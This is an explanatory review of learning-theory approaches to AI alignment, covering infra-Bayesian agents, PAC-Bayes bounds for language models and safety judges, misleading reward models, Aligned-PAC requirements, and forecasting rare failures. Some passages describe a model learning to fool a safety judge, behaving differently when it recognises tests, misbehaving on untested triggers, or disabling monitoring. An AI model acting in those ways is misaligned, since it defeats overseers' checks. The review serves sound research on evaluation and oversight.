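In the AXRP interview, Kosoy said that any mathematical model in which alignment is provable will have to deal with non-realizability. Kosoy next planned to prove regret bounds, first for bandits and then for decision processes in which actions have lasting effects. The 2024 and 2025 papers carried out part of this plan. Even if nobody builds an exact infra-Bayesian agent, Kosoy expects the theory to offer insights into real AI systems by treating them as approximations of such agents.

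Computation is the main obstacle, since the algorithms with the best guarantees search over whole sets of hypotheses and worst cases. One way to reduce this computation is to simplify the world model. Gelb describes decision processes in which a credal set replaces the exact probabilities of the next state. Designers can merge many detailed states into one and let the set cover the omitted details, while keeping a guarantee for the original problem.

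Kosoy has also proposed a logic for building complicated hypotheses out of simple ones. Intersecting two credal sets works like "and", and taking the smallest convex set that contains both works like "or". Kosoy hoped that reasoning in this logic might be easier for a computer than reasoning in classical logic, where even simple problems can be intractable, but said in the interview that nobody had proved this. Aryal and colleagues plan to extend their agent to decisions with several steps, and some of that work is under way.

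## PAC learning and guarantees that training success extends to intended behaviour

PAC learning requires only that the sample come from the same distribution as the new cases, not that any hypothesis be true. A PAC guarantee can still be inadequate for alignment because it may be so loose that it allows any error rate, as guarantees for large neural networks long were. Even a tight guarantee covers only the loss and data that the developers chose, which may not reflect what they wanted.

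### Networks that can memorize anything

The PAC bound for a finite class grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. A network with 1.6 million parameters of 32 bits each can represent up to about $2^{53{,}000{,}000}$ rules. With 50,000 training images, the bound guarantees only that the network's error rate on new images is at most 38 above that of the best rule. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1.

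Measuring the richness of the class, as the VC dimension does, doesn't help. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) trained a network of this size on CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten categories. With the true labels, and without techniques that discourage complicated solutions, the network classified all the training images and 86% of the test images correctly. When trained on random labels instead, it again matched every training label, but its test accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing.

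A bound that depends only on the class of rules and the number of images has to hold for both the random and the true labels. With random labels, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 90 points, so the bound must allow a gap at least that large. That makes it useless for the true labels, where the gap was 14 points. Standard remedies such as penalizing large weights improved test accuracy somewhat, but the network could generalize without them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the experiment as a puzzle for the classical account.

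### Guarantees from compression

Newer bounds depend on the particular rule that training found, and in particular on how briefly one can describe it. For a single rule chosen before seeing the data, ordinary statistics gives a bound that fails with some small probability. To cover all rules at once, theorists divide the total failure probability $\delta$ among them and give a rule with an $L$-bit description the share $2^{-L}\delta$. If no description is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most $\delta$. For losses between 0 and 1 and $n$ independent examples, every rule $h$ then satisfies

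$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\hat R(h)$ is its average loss on the examples and $R(h)$ its expected loss on new ones. This is a simple PAC-Bayes bound, so called because the shares act as a prior over rules.

The formula gives different bounds for Zhang and colleagues' two cases. Describing a network that has memorized 50,000 random labels in ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, because the description must include every label, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. A network that has found real regularities may have a much shorter description.

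*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first informative bounds for pretrained language models, but the compression it required damaged the text the models wrote. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counted individual tokens instead of whole documents as data. This provided far more data points, and the paper gave informative bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B with much milder compression.

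In a typical case from *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), the training loss is about 2 nats per token, equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Random guessing among 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11 nats. The paper's bound adds about 1.8 nats to the training loss, so it guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 45 equally likely tokens.

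*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest bounds of this kind by describing a model by its training run instead of its parameters. A student model proposes random pieces of text, and a teacher model trained on real data picks which one the student learns from next. Anyone with the same random number generator can rebuild the student from the list of picks. Where student and teacher already agree, recording a pick takes almost no bits. The description comes to about one bit per parameter, compared with four for the best earlier bounds. By Finzi and colleagues' formula, this would cut the largest term from about 1.5 nats to 0.4. Larger models also needed fewer bits per parameter, so the guarantee improves with scale. The guarantee applies to the student, not to the teacher it imitates.

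These results help explain why language models generalize, but they concern only how well a model predicts the next token of existing text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of text a model generates may matter more.

### Bounds for reasoning models and safety judges

Two papers from 2026 bring the guarantees closer to alignment. Both certify a fine-tuned model, so only the change to the base model has to be described.

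Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on checkable tasks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They taught a second copy to imitate it using an update about 15,000 times more compressible. The guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the base model's and within 6% to 11% of what the second copy achieved. The guarantee covers only new tasks from the training distribution, and an answer counts as a success if the automatic check accepts it, even if it is wrong.

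In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) proved upper bounds on the error rates of safety judges, which are models that decide whether another model's response is safe. Their most compact update to an eight-billion-parameter judge takes up 80 bits. With 792 labelled examples, the simple formula above bounds such a judge's error rate on new cases at 19 percentage points above its training error. The paper uses a tighter formula. A standard fine-tuning update takes up at least 800,000 bits, and its guarantee was vacuous even with 300,000 examples. On that larger dataset, the bounds for judges with compact updates were 17% to 23%, depending on the base model. These judges' actual error rates were 2 to 7 percentage points higher than those of judges with standard updates.

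The guarantee requires that the base model be independent of the examples, which is hard to verify for public benchmarks. It also no longer holds if developers change the monitored model, its system prompt or the mix of prompts. Training the monitored model against the judge would be a particularly bad change, because the model could learn to write responses that the judge misclassifies.

An ordinary held-out test can give a better guarantee. For a judge fixed before testing, $L$ is zero. If developers trained on half of the 792 examples and tested on the other 396, the formula would put the true error rate at most 6 points above the measured one. But compression lets developers use every example for both training and certification, which matters when labels are scarce.

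### Accurate reward models that mislead

A guarantee of low average error is much less useful if another system will search for the errors. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible responses that people rank consistently, and evaluators test two reward models on all 4,950 pairs. The first model puts the worst response at the top and ranks the other 99 correctly. It gets 99 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 98.0%. The second reverses the order of the 15 worst responses and gets 105 pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 97.9%. A policy that maximizes the first model's reward always gives the worst response, while one that maximizes the second's always gives the best, even though the first model is more accurate.

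*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared reward models' errors with the regret of the policies trained on them and also concluded that accuracy alone can fail to reveal overoptimization.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve the problem. A reward model can have an arbitrarily small average error and still give the highest score to a terrible response that the base policy almost never produces. A policy that maximizes this reward then has close to the largest possible regret. Developers therefore need either a limit on how far the policy moves from the base policy, such as a χ² penalty, or a different kind of guarantee.

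### Treating requirements as the sample

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose a different kind of guarantee, which they call Aligned-PAC learning. Designers write many specific requirements instead of trying to express everything they want in one loss. The question is then whether a model that meets the requirements used in training also meets new ones.

Their main example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Suppose one model predicts routine driving better than another by 0.001 nats per decision, but in a hazard that occurs once in 100,000 decisions, it assigns a 50% probability to hitting an obstacle. The hazard adds only about 0.000007 nats to its average loss, so the more dangerous model gets the better score.

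In Aligned-PAC, each requirement consists of a loss $\ell$, a distribution of examples $\mathcal D$ and a threshold $\tau$ for acceptable loss. One requirement might limit collisions in hazardous situations, and another might demand a full stop at stop signs. The requirements are independent draws from a population $\mathcal T$, and the aim is to minimize the probability that the model $h$ violates a randomly drawn one:

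$$\mathbb{P}_{(\ell,\mathcal D,\tau)\sim\mathcal T}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\Big].$$

Once a model meets a threshold, doing even better on that requirement earns nothing, so smooth routine driving can't make up for collisions.

To measure how well training success carries over, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the squared amount by which a model exceeds a threshold. Let $r_t(h)$ be the model's expected loss on requirement $t$, and let

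$$R(h;\mathcal Q) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal Q}\big[\max\{0,\ r_t(h)-\tau_t\}^2\big].$$

The misalignment gap is $R(h;\mathcal T) - R(h;\mathcal T_{\text{train}})$, the average violation across the whole population of requirements minus the average across the training requirements. A model can have a small gap and still be bad if it violates the training requirements too.

Evaluators can estimate the gap by drawing $N$ new requirements from the population and $N$ from the training set, then testing the model on $k$ fresh examples of each. If all losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, the first theorem guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ for

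$$N = \left\lceil\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil, \qquad k = \left\lceil\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the evaluation needs 3,506 fresh requirements with ten examples each, plus another 35,060 examples from the training requirements, for a total of 70,120 examples. The formula does not include the network's size because the model is fixed before the evaluation starts.

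An error of 0.1 is larger than it seems, because the violations are squared. A model that met every training requirement but exceeded every other threshold by 0.3 would have a gap of only 0.09, and the estimate could still be zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, evaluators would need about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. A more elaborate estimator tests most requirements on very few examples, so the number of examples grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ rather than $1/\varepsilon^3$. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

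Certifying a model takes far fewer examples if it passes every test. If a model passes 60 fresh requirements, each tested on 35 examples (2,100 in total), evaluators can conclude with 95% confidence that its loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on at most 10% of requirements. However, a good model may fail a test by bad luck, especially if its true loss is close to some of the thresholds.

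### Where the requirements come from

The paper also describes a training method that repeatedly trains a new model, giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models failed. It then picks one of these models at random for each task. The proof assumes that a single model could meet every requirement by a margin, and that training reliably produces a model close to the best one for any weighting. Even under these assumptions, the theorem requires about 32,000 rounds of training for 1,000 requirements and a net margin of 0.1, and it guarantees success only on the training requirements.

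Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many training requirements a learner needs before its success extends to new ones. The compression argument gives one sufficient number, if evaluators can measure each expected loss exactly. For an 80-bit update, about 2,900 training requirements would be enough to keep the violation rate on new requirements within ten percentage points of the training rate. The same formula gives about 28 million for an 800,000-bit update.

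The most important open problem is where the population of requirements comes from. Every guarantee is relative to that population, and the mathematics does not ensure that the population represents what people want. A thousand near-copies of one requirement add little, and a requirement that nobody thought of has no weight. Even a listed requirement may have too little weight to matter. If "do not disable the monitoring system" makes up one thousandth of the population, a model can violate it every time and still satisfy a certificate that allows a 10% violation rate.

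Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements from a description of the intended behaviour. A fixed generator would provide the independent draws the theorems need, but it might share blind spots with the model under test. A generator that searches for the model's weaknesses might find more important requirements, but the theorems would no longer apply. The paper has no experiments, so it is unclear how well either would work.

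### When choosing a good response is learnable

Hanneke, Wang and Xu study a narrower problem in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*. A base policy generates several responses to each prompt, people mark which are good, and a learner must pick a good one for new prompts. The learner has only the marked examples and a class of possible reward functions, each scoring a response 1 or 0, whereas most theory of best-of-N assumes a reward model is given.

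Hanneke, Wang and Xu prove that a class of reward functions is learnable if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. Given $d$ pairs of responses, each pair with its prompt, there are $2^d$ ways to choose a winner in every pair. The dimension is at least $d$ if, for some such set of pairs, every choice of winners has a reward function in the class that scores all the winners 1 and all the losers 0. Their learner first learns to compare two responses, then runs a tournament among the candidates.

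Choosing a good response can be far easier than judging every response. Suppose a response is good if it is shorter than some limit, and the limit varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt. No amount of data would teach a learner to classify responses to new prompts correctly, and the VC dimension is infinite. But a longer response is never good when a shorter one is bad, so the alignment dimension is zero and the learner can pick the shortest response.

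The theorem assumes that the true reward function is in the class and that, for almost every prompt, the base policy has at least some fixed chance of giving a good response. If that chance is 20%, 24 candidates are enough to include a good one 99% of the time. For neural networks, the result probably has the same weakness as the VC dimension. A network that can fit random labels can presumably also fit almost any pattern of winners, so its alignment dimension would be too large for a useful guarantee.

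### What a clean test record proves

Evaluators can already use the simplest case of this reasoning, in which one fixed model takes $n$ independent tests and passes them all. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives the highest failure rate that 95% confidence leaves open:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

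No assumption about the network is necessary, but a useful bound on rare failures requires a very large number of tests.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per billion queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A model that never fails on such a set could therefore still fail millions of times a day in deployment.

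Imperfect scoring and reused tests weaken the bound further. If an automated judge catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to $6/n$. If a developer tries 100 versions of a model on the same tests and releases one that passes, the limit is about $7.6/n$. The bound does not apply if developers train on the tests or if the model behaves differently because it recognizes them.

### Forecasting rare failures

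Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to get more information from each test. A single response to a dangerous question shows only whether the model gave the harmful information that time. But a model that almost always refuses still has a small probability of answering, and evaluators can estimate that probability by sampling many responses or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer. Most of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries for which this probability is highest.

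Their method extrapolates from those queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of a harmful answer that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that $-\ln Q(n)$ often shrinks as a power of $n$. Jones and colleagues fit this curve to the ten riskiest queries in the evaluation and extend it. For example, suppose $Q(100)$ is about 6 in a million and $Q(1{,}000)$ about 120 in a million. Then a tenfold increase in $n$ reduces $-\ln Q$ by a quarter, from 12 to 9. Two more tenfold increases, each reducing it by another quarter, bring it to about 5.1, so the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is 0.6%.

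They tested this on questions about making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, with two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

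Unlike the $3/n$ rule, this forecast has no guarantee. It also assumes that the queries in deployment resemble those in the evaluation, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. The method works because rare failures usually have more common near misses. But if a model misbehaved only in response to a trigger that never occurred in testing, there might be no near misses to extrapolate from.

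## Who produced these models, and how ideas reached practice

Most of the researchers behind these models belong to one of three groups: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and its associates, the students and collaborators of Marcus Hutter and Stuart Russell, and academic learning theorists who turned to RLHF after 2022. They had different goals for the theory, and those with the most ambitious goals have had the least contact with working systems.

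### MIRI and the learning-theoretic agenda

MIRI began looking for a mathematical theory of safe AI before the deep learning boom, when nobody knew what an advanced AI system would look like. In *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*, the Future of Life Institute's summary of a $250,000 grant, MIRI researchers proposed toy models of the safety problems such systems would raise. They compared the work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the rocket equation in 1903, long before a rocket could reach space. One of their toy models described an agent with no incentive to resist its programmers' corrections.

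Kosoy worked in the software industry, mostly on computer vision, and at first did alignment research in spare time and posted it on LessWrong. MIRI later began to fund this work, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund, as Kosoy told Will Petillo in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*. The resulting programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, starts from AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that might describe its world, gives shorter programs more initial weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, it assumes that the world is simpler than the agent, and its goals could be anything. Kosoy's agenda tries to fill such gaps, using infra-Bayesianism to avoid assuming a simple world.

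By Kosoy's account, MIRI has since turned to outreach and policy because its researchers believed that too little time remained to develop a theory. Kosoy expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, and argued that regulation could only delay it, and that somebody would still have to use the extra time to build the theory. AI has advanced so quickly since then that Kosoy's estimate now looks optimistic, but the argument about regulation does not depend on it.

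*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* counts three people working on Kosoy's agenda. It estimates that more than 500, mostly at AI companies, work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting models by optimizing their output. Kosoy now leads research at a group called CORAL and pursues the same agenda as a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Israel. Kosoy's proposal on the funding site Manifund, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, sought money to hire CORAL's third researcher and raised none. Because so few people work on the agenda, slow progress is weak evidence against its ideas.

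### Hutter, Russell and their students

Hutter's students used idealized agents like AIXI to work out how a very capable learner might go wrong. Michael Cohen wrote the papers on pessimistic agents and cautious imitation with Hutter, then later moved to the University of California, Berkeley, where Russell works. At Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Plaut starts from the premise that nobody can design or learn in advance a reward function that is correct in every situation, so an agent will sometimes be uncertain what to do. Plaut studies how the agent can detect these situations and what it should do in them, such as ask for help.

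Some of these researchers later joined AI companies. Jan Leike wrote a doctoral thesis on idealized agents under Hutter, then co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, *AI Safety Gridworlds* and the InstructGPT paper. InstructGPT's training method uses no theorem about idealized agents, so the theory seems to have been part of Leike's training as a researcher but not a source of the method. The case is an exception, because a researcher's work on both a theory and a system is usually good evidence that one influenced the other.

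### Learning theorists and RLHF

Academic learning theorists mostly set out to explain and improve methods that engineers already used. Dylan Foster, who wrote *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* with Rakhlin, also co-wrote the papers on χ²-preference optimization and the limits of best-of-N. RLHF could be treated as a contextual bandit with a fixed batch of data, a problem these researchers had studied for years, so they could apply existing tools such as coverage and pessimism. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua took their main example, a self-driving car, from their work at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company.

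Such work can move quickly from a formula to an experiment. χPO replaces one function in the DPO loss, so Huang and colleagues could test it by training an existing language model. Kosoy told Petillo that there was almost no such exchange between theory and experiment in Kosoy's and MIRI's research, and hoped to set up an experimental group to change that.

### Public money for learning theory

Governments have recently become important funders. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from public, commercial and philanthropic backers. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 teams applied and 60 received grants. The fund has grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. For comparison, Transformer calculated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*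 that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the launch.

Learning theory is one of the programme's research priorities, and some of the open problems in UK AISI's *Learning Theory* come directly from Kosoy's agenda:

- Can an algorithm keep its regret sublinear if the world contains traps and the true world is not among its hypotheses?
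- Do infra-Bayesian learners settle into stable behaviour when they repeatedly play against changing opponents?
- Kosoy has extended the Littlestone dimension to learners that may give several answers at once. Does this measure predict how well a neural network resists jailbreaks?

But most of the list concerns how neural networks train and generalize. UK AISI also asks for guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware of the most advanced systems, so that proofs apply to real systems rather than to "theoretical proxies".

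Several of the grants went to theorists and statisticians. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two. Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system. John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, will study what data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Brooks (2026) describes Canadian projects in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. Linglong Kong will develop a statistical theory of whether corrective fine-tuning is a trustworthy safeguard against resistant behaviour, and Bei Jiang will apply the statistics of rare events to failures that ordinary testing would never catch. The Canadian projects receive $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year.

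It is unclear how long this support will last. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* states that the programme is closed to applications and that a similar one in 2026 is unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Theory is also a small part of what private funders look for. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals listed 21 research areas. One was "Theoretical study of inductive biases", the tendencies that lead a network to learn one rule over another that fits the same data, but it was not one of the funder's favourites.

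### Where the KL penalty came from

Quantilizers and the KL penalty both keep an optimized system close to a trusted policy. Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015. Two years later, Natasha Jaques and colleagues used a KL penalty to fine-tune networks that generate sequences such as melodies. Quantilizers could therefore have inspired the penalty, but the other evidence suggests a different source.

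The 2017 paper's title describes its method as "KL-control", the name of an older branch of control theory that penalizes a controller for pushing a system away from how it would behave if left alone. Emanuel Todorov had published on such problems by 2006. When Ziegler and colleagues applied a KL penalty to GPT-2 in 2019, they wrote that they were following Jaques and colleagues. OpenAI kept the penalty in its later work on summarization, led by Nisan Stiennon, and in its InstructGPT paper, led by Long Ouyang.

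The mathematics fits this history. KL control leads to the closed-form solution that DPO later inverted. A quantilizer's sharp cut-off does not resemble that solution. Jaques and colleagues also had a different purpose from Taylor's. They wanted a network to keep what it had learned from real melodies while it improved on them, and Ziegler and colleagues similarly wanted text to stay coherent, whereas Taylor wanted to limit harm that the designers could not see.

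Cohen and colleagues discuss both lines of work and call quantilization "closely related" to KL-regularized reinforcement learning, but they don't suggest that either came from the other. They also mention that KL penalties are used to make reinforcement learning more stable and efficient. One line of work may still have informally influenced the other, because the two communities overlapped. Paul Christiano, for example, co-wrote the 2019 paper and had earlier done research with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. But control theorists and alignment researchers most likely developed their methods independently. Both needed a way to improve on a policy without departing too far from it, and they chose different measures of distance.

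### The argument over theory

Kosoy's main argument for theory is that experience with current systems may not carry over to later ones. A measured trend can continue smoothly until a system starts to behave completely differently. Kosoy told Petillo that developers who rely on trends look only one step ahead, and "you don't see the cliff that's three steps ahead of you". Kosoy calls fixing problems as they appear a band-aid, because developers will eventually miss a dangerous problem or notice one they have no idea how to fix.

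A trend can hold without a theory to explain it. OpenAI's overoptimization curve for best-of-N correctly predicted results far beyond the data it was fitted to, but the fit gave no reason to expect this and would have given no warning if the curve had changed shape. Theory can't yet provide such warnings for neural networks either. Kosoy acknowledges that nobody has a good mathematical explanation of why deep learning works, and says this is why the agenda does not focus on deep learning.

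Kosoy sees three ways the theory could still become useful. Researchers might explain deep learning and combine that explanation with a theory of agents. They might build AI from new algorithms that they understand from the start. Or they might design practical systems by analogy with simple algorithms that provably work, as researchers did when they based deep Q-learning, a method for training neural networks, on the much simpler Q-learning. The third route is the most realistic in the near term, since Safe RLHF and χPO already adapt simpler methods in this way, although a method adapted by analogy may not keep the original's guarantee.

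Skeptics of such theory usually object that it is too far from real systems. UK AISI, which funds theory, wants it to advance together with experiments and engineering, and warns that "theoretical protocols are not useful unless efficient implementations can be found". Some theorists see no need for experiments. *Agent foundations* describes days spent reading mathematics and trying to prove theorems, and says that any experiment would amount to "checking a box on a bureaucratic form". But if no experiment bears on a theory, researchers can't use experiments to discover that it is wrong about the systems people build.

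Other supporters value theory for helping people ask the right question. Kosoy told AXRP that one aim of infra-Bayesianism is "de-confusion", in this case about what it means for an agent to learn in a world that none of its hypotheses describes. There is some evidence that questions spread more widely than algorithms. UK AISI notes that training on fresh data bounds only average regret, so a single disastrous error could still occur, and asks how to prevent one. Plaut and colleagues built their model around the same problem. The computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, an adviser to the Alignment Project, defends provable guarantees on similar grounds, saying on UK AISI's website that they are appropriate wherever a solution "must be robust to optimization pressure".

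MIRI's comparison with rockets implies that theory should come before the machine. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland instead compares AI to high-pressure steam engines, which people found too valuable to give up despite their accidents. Thermodynamics explained the engines only decades later. Hoogland works on singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks change during training. Kosoy considers it better connected to experiments than most alignment theory. RLHF has so far developed more like steam engines. Engineers were already using KL penalties and best-of-N before theorists worked out when these methods fail.

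### When proofs become cheap

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science, the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. The 3SUM hypothesis held that the time needed to find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of $n$ numbers must grow essentially as $n^2$. The paper lowers the exponent to 1.9992.

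AI systems that can do this could greatly speed up alignment theory. Kosoy argues that the field does not have to wait for data, because algorithms are mathematical objects people can study directly. An AI system might find an efficient algorithm for infra-Bayesian learning, or prove that none exists. It might also tighten the very loose bound on how often the cautious imitator asks for help.

*Theory uplift differentially benefits safety* argues that such help favours safety. Developers can improve AI capabilities by trying many things and keeping what works, but a safety measure has to work every time, so it depends more on theory. The essay adds that progress will be limited by how well people can specify what they want the AI to prove. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes something similar in pure mathematics. The exact statement and proof of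 one theorem were straightforward, but the hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to express.

In alignment, the definitions also have to fit the world and people's values. A computer can check the proof of Taylor's bound, but the proof does not establish how much hidden harm a particular base policy does. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee requires a suitable measure of similarity between situations, and only experiments can show whether a given network provides one. AI systems may help propose better assumptions, but someone still has to test them against real systems.

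Some critics object to what a definition implies. In a 2023 post listed in LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, David Matolcsi criticizes the theory for leading to a "monotonicity principle". Under this principle, an agent can never prefer that fewer computations take place, so it can't regard a life of suffering as worse than no life. Proving that the principle follows from the definitions would strengthen Matolcsi's case for changing them.

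Making proofs easier to produce also makes it riskier to rely on conjectures. Kosoy suggested to Petillo that safety arguments might rest on well-supported conjectures, as cryptography does, but the two assumptions that were disproved in October had been well supported too. The practical effect of lowering the 3SUM exponent from 2 to 1.9992 is small. For a list of a million numbers, it reduces the number of steps by only about 1%, ignoring constant factors. But any theorem that needs the old assumption to be exactly true has lost its support. A safety argument based on a conjecture should therefore still work if the conjecture is slightly false.

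## What makes a toy model informative

A toy model describes a world that does not exist, so a theorem about it cannot by itself establish anything about a real AI system. Toy models in physics, biology and economics have the same limitation, and philosophers of science have asked what anyone can learn from them. Their answers suggest ways to compare the toy models used in AI alignment.

### Possible and actual explanations

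Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a favourite example among philosophers. It starts with dimes and pennies scattered over a grid, with some squares left empty. Whenever fewer than a third of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, the coin moves to the nearest empty square where at least a third are. Sharply divided neighbourhoods soon form, even though a coin stays put when up to two thirds of its neighbours are of the other kind.

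Strong segregation can therefore arise from mild preferences. But the model does not show that Chicago became segregated in this way, because it leaves out income, education and many other factors. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) say that such a model gives how-possibly understanding, because it shows one way the phenomenon could arise. A model gives how-actually understanding only if it identifies the factors that produce the phenomenon.

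They argue that a toy model can give how-actually understanding if it belongs to a well-confirmed theory that justifies its simplifications. A model of only the Earth and the Sun leaves out the Moon and the other planets, but Newtonian mechanics specifies how to add them. No comparable theory specifies how to add a trained neural network to a bandit problem, so most alignment models are more like Schelling's.

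Researchers can still make such models more realistic by trial and error. In one model of incomes, borrowed from the physics of gases, people have no preferences or expectations and exchange all their money whenever they meet. A later version in which they save some of it fits real income data better. Huang and colleagues similarly added tuned parameters to the formula for χ²-preference optimization (χPO) to keep training stable.

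*Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) describes three ways to reason from a model to the world. Suppose a factor F produces a result R in the model. Someone who observes both F and R in the world may infer that F causes R there too. Someone who observes only F may predict R, and someone who observes only R may infer F. All three inferences go beyond what a theorem about the model proves.

The theory of KL penalties shows how the inference from R to F can go wrong. Heavy-tailed reward errors cause overoptimization in the toy model. Trained language models also overoptimize, but this doesn't establish that real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, and the two that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. They had found a possible cause of overoptimization, but no evidence that it was the actual cause.

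Sugden thinks such inferences are more reasonable when the model world is credible, in the way that a realistic novel is. The model's assumptions should fit together and agree with what people know about real causes. Credibility matters less for a worst-case guarantee. The proof that quantilizers are optimal uses an adversary who sees the policy and then puts the hidden cost where it does the most harm. The bound on harm holds for every assignment of non-negative costs, so it does not matter that hardly anyone believes hidden costs arise this way.

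Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that certain very simple models explain because there is an account of why the details that distinguish many different systems do not affect their large-scale behaviour, not because the models share features with real systems. There is such an account for best-of-N sampling. The bound on the density ratio does not depend on the size of the language model, the design of the reward model or the subject of the prompt, because the method can return only a response that it has drawn.

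Overoptimization curves have no such account yet. Similar formulas fit the curves for reward models of many sizes, and one of them fits both reinforcement learning and DPO. The existing theory explains why the curves rise, but not why they decline in such similar ways.

### Five tests

These ideas suggest five questions to ask about an alignment model:

1. Does its conclusion survive when researchers relax an assumption they know to be false?
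2. Can anyone measure its central quantity in a real system?
3. Did it predict a failure before anyone saw it, or help people choose between two explanations of one?
4. Does it tell an engineer what to change?
5. Is it simple enough for people to learn something when it fails?

The table gives rough verdicts for eight families of models.

| Model | Survives relaxed assumptions | Measurable quantity | Predicts or diagnoses a failure | Tells engineers what to change | Failures teach something |
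|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference bandits and DPO | Partly: breaks if the environment reacts randomly | Yes: probability ratios | Mostly explains failures afterwards | Yes: the training loss | Yes |
| Quantilizers and best-of-N | Partly: breaks if hidden benefits have no limit | Partly: density ratio, but not hidden cost | No | Yes: $q$ or $N$ | Partly |
| KL limits and heavy tails | The warning does, the reassurance does not | Partly: tail of the reward, but not of its error | Yes: separates two explanations | Partly: cap the reward | Yes |
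| Coverage and pessimism | Partly: χPO needs consistent preferences | Partly: coverage of a known policy only | Partly: χPO degrades less than DPO, as predicted | Yes: the penalty or $N$ | Partly |
| Traps, constraints and gridworlds | Partly: resets remove the traps | Yes, in simulation | Yes, in the gridworlds | Yes: an adjustable multiplier | Yes |
| Asking for help | No: needs a sound measure of similarity | Partly: number of questions, but not similarity | Explains badly timed questions afterwards | Not yet | Yes |
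| Infra-Bayesianism | Partly: needs a true partial description | Not in trained networks | Not in trained networks | Not yet | Partly |
| PAC learning | Partly: covers any network, but not new kinds of data | Yes: description length and test errors | Yes: random labels ruled out one explanation | Yes: how many tests to run | Yes |

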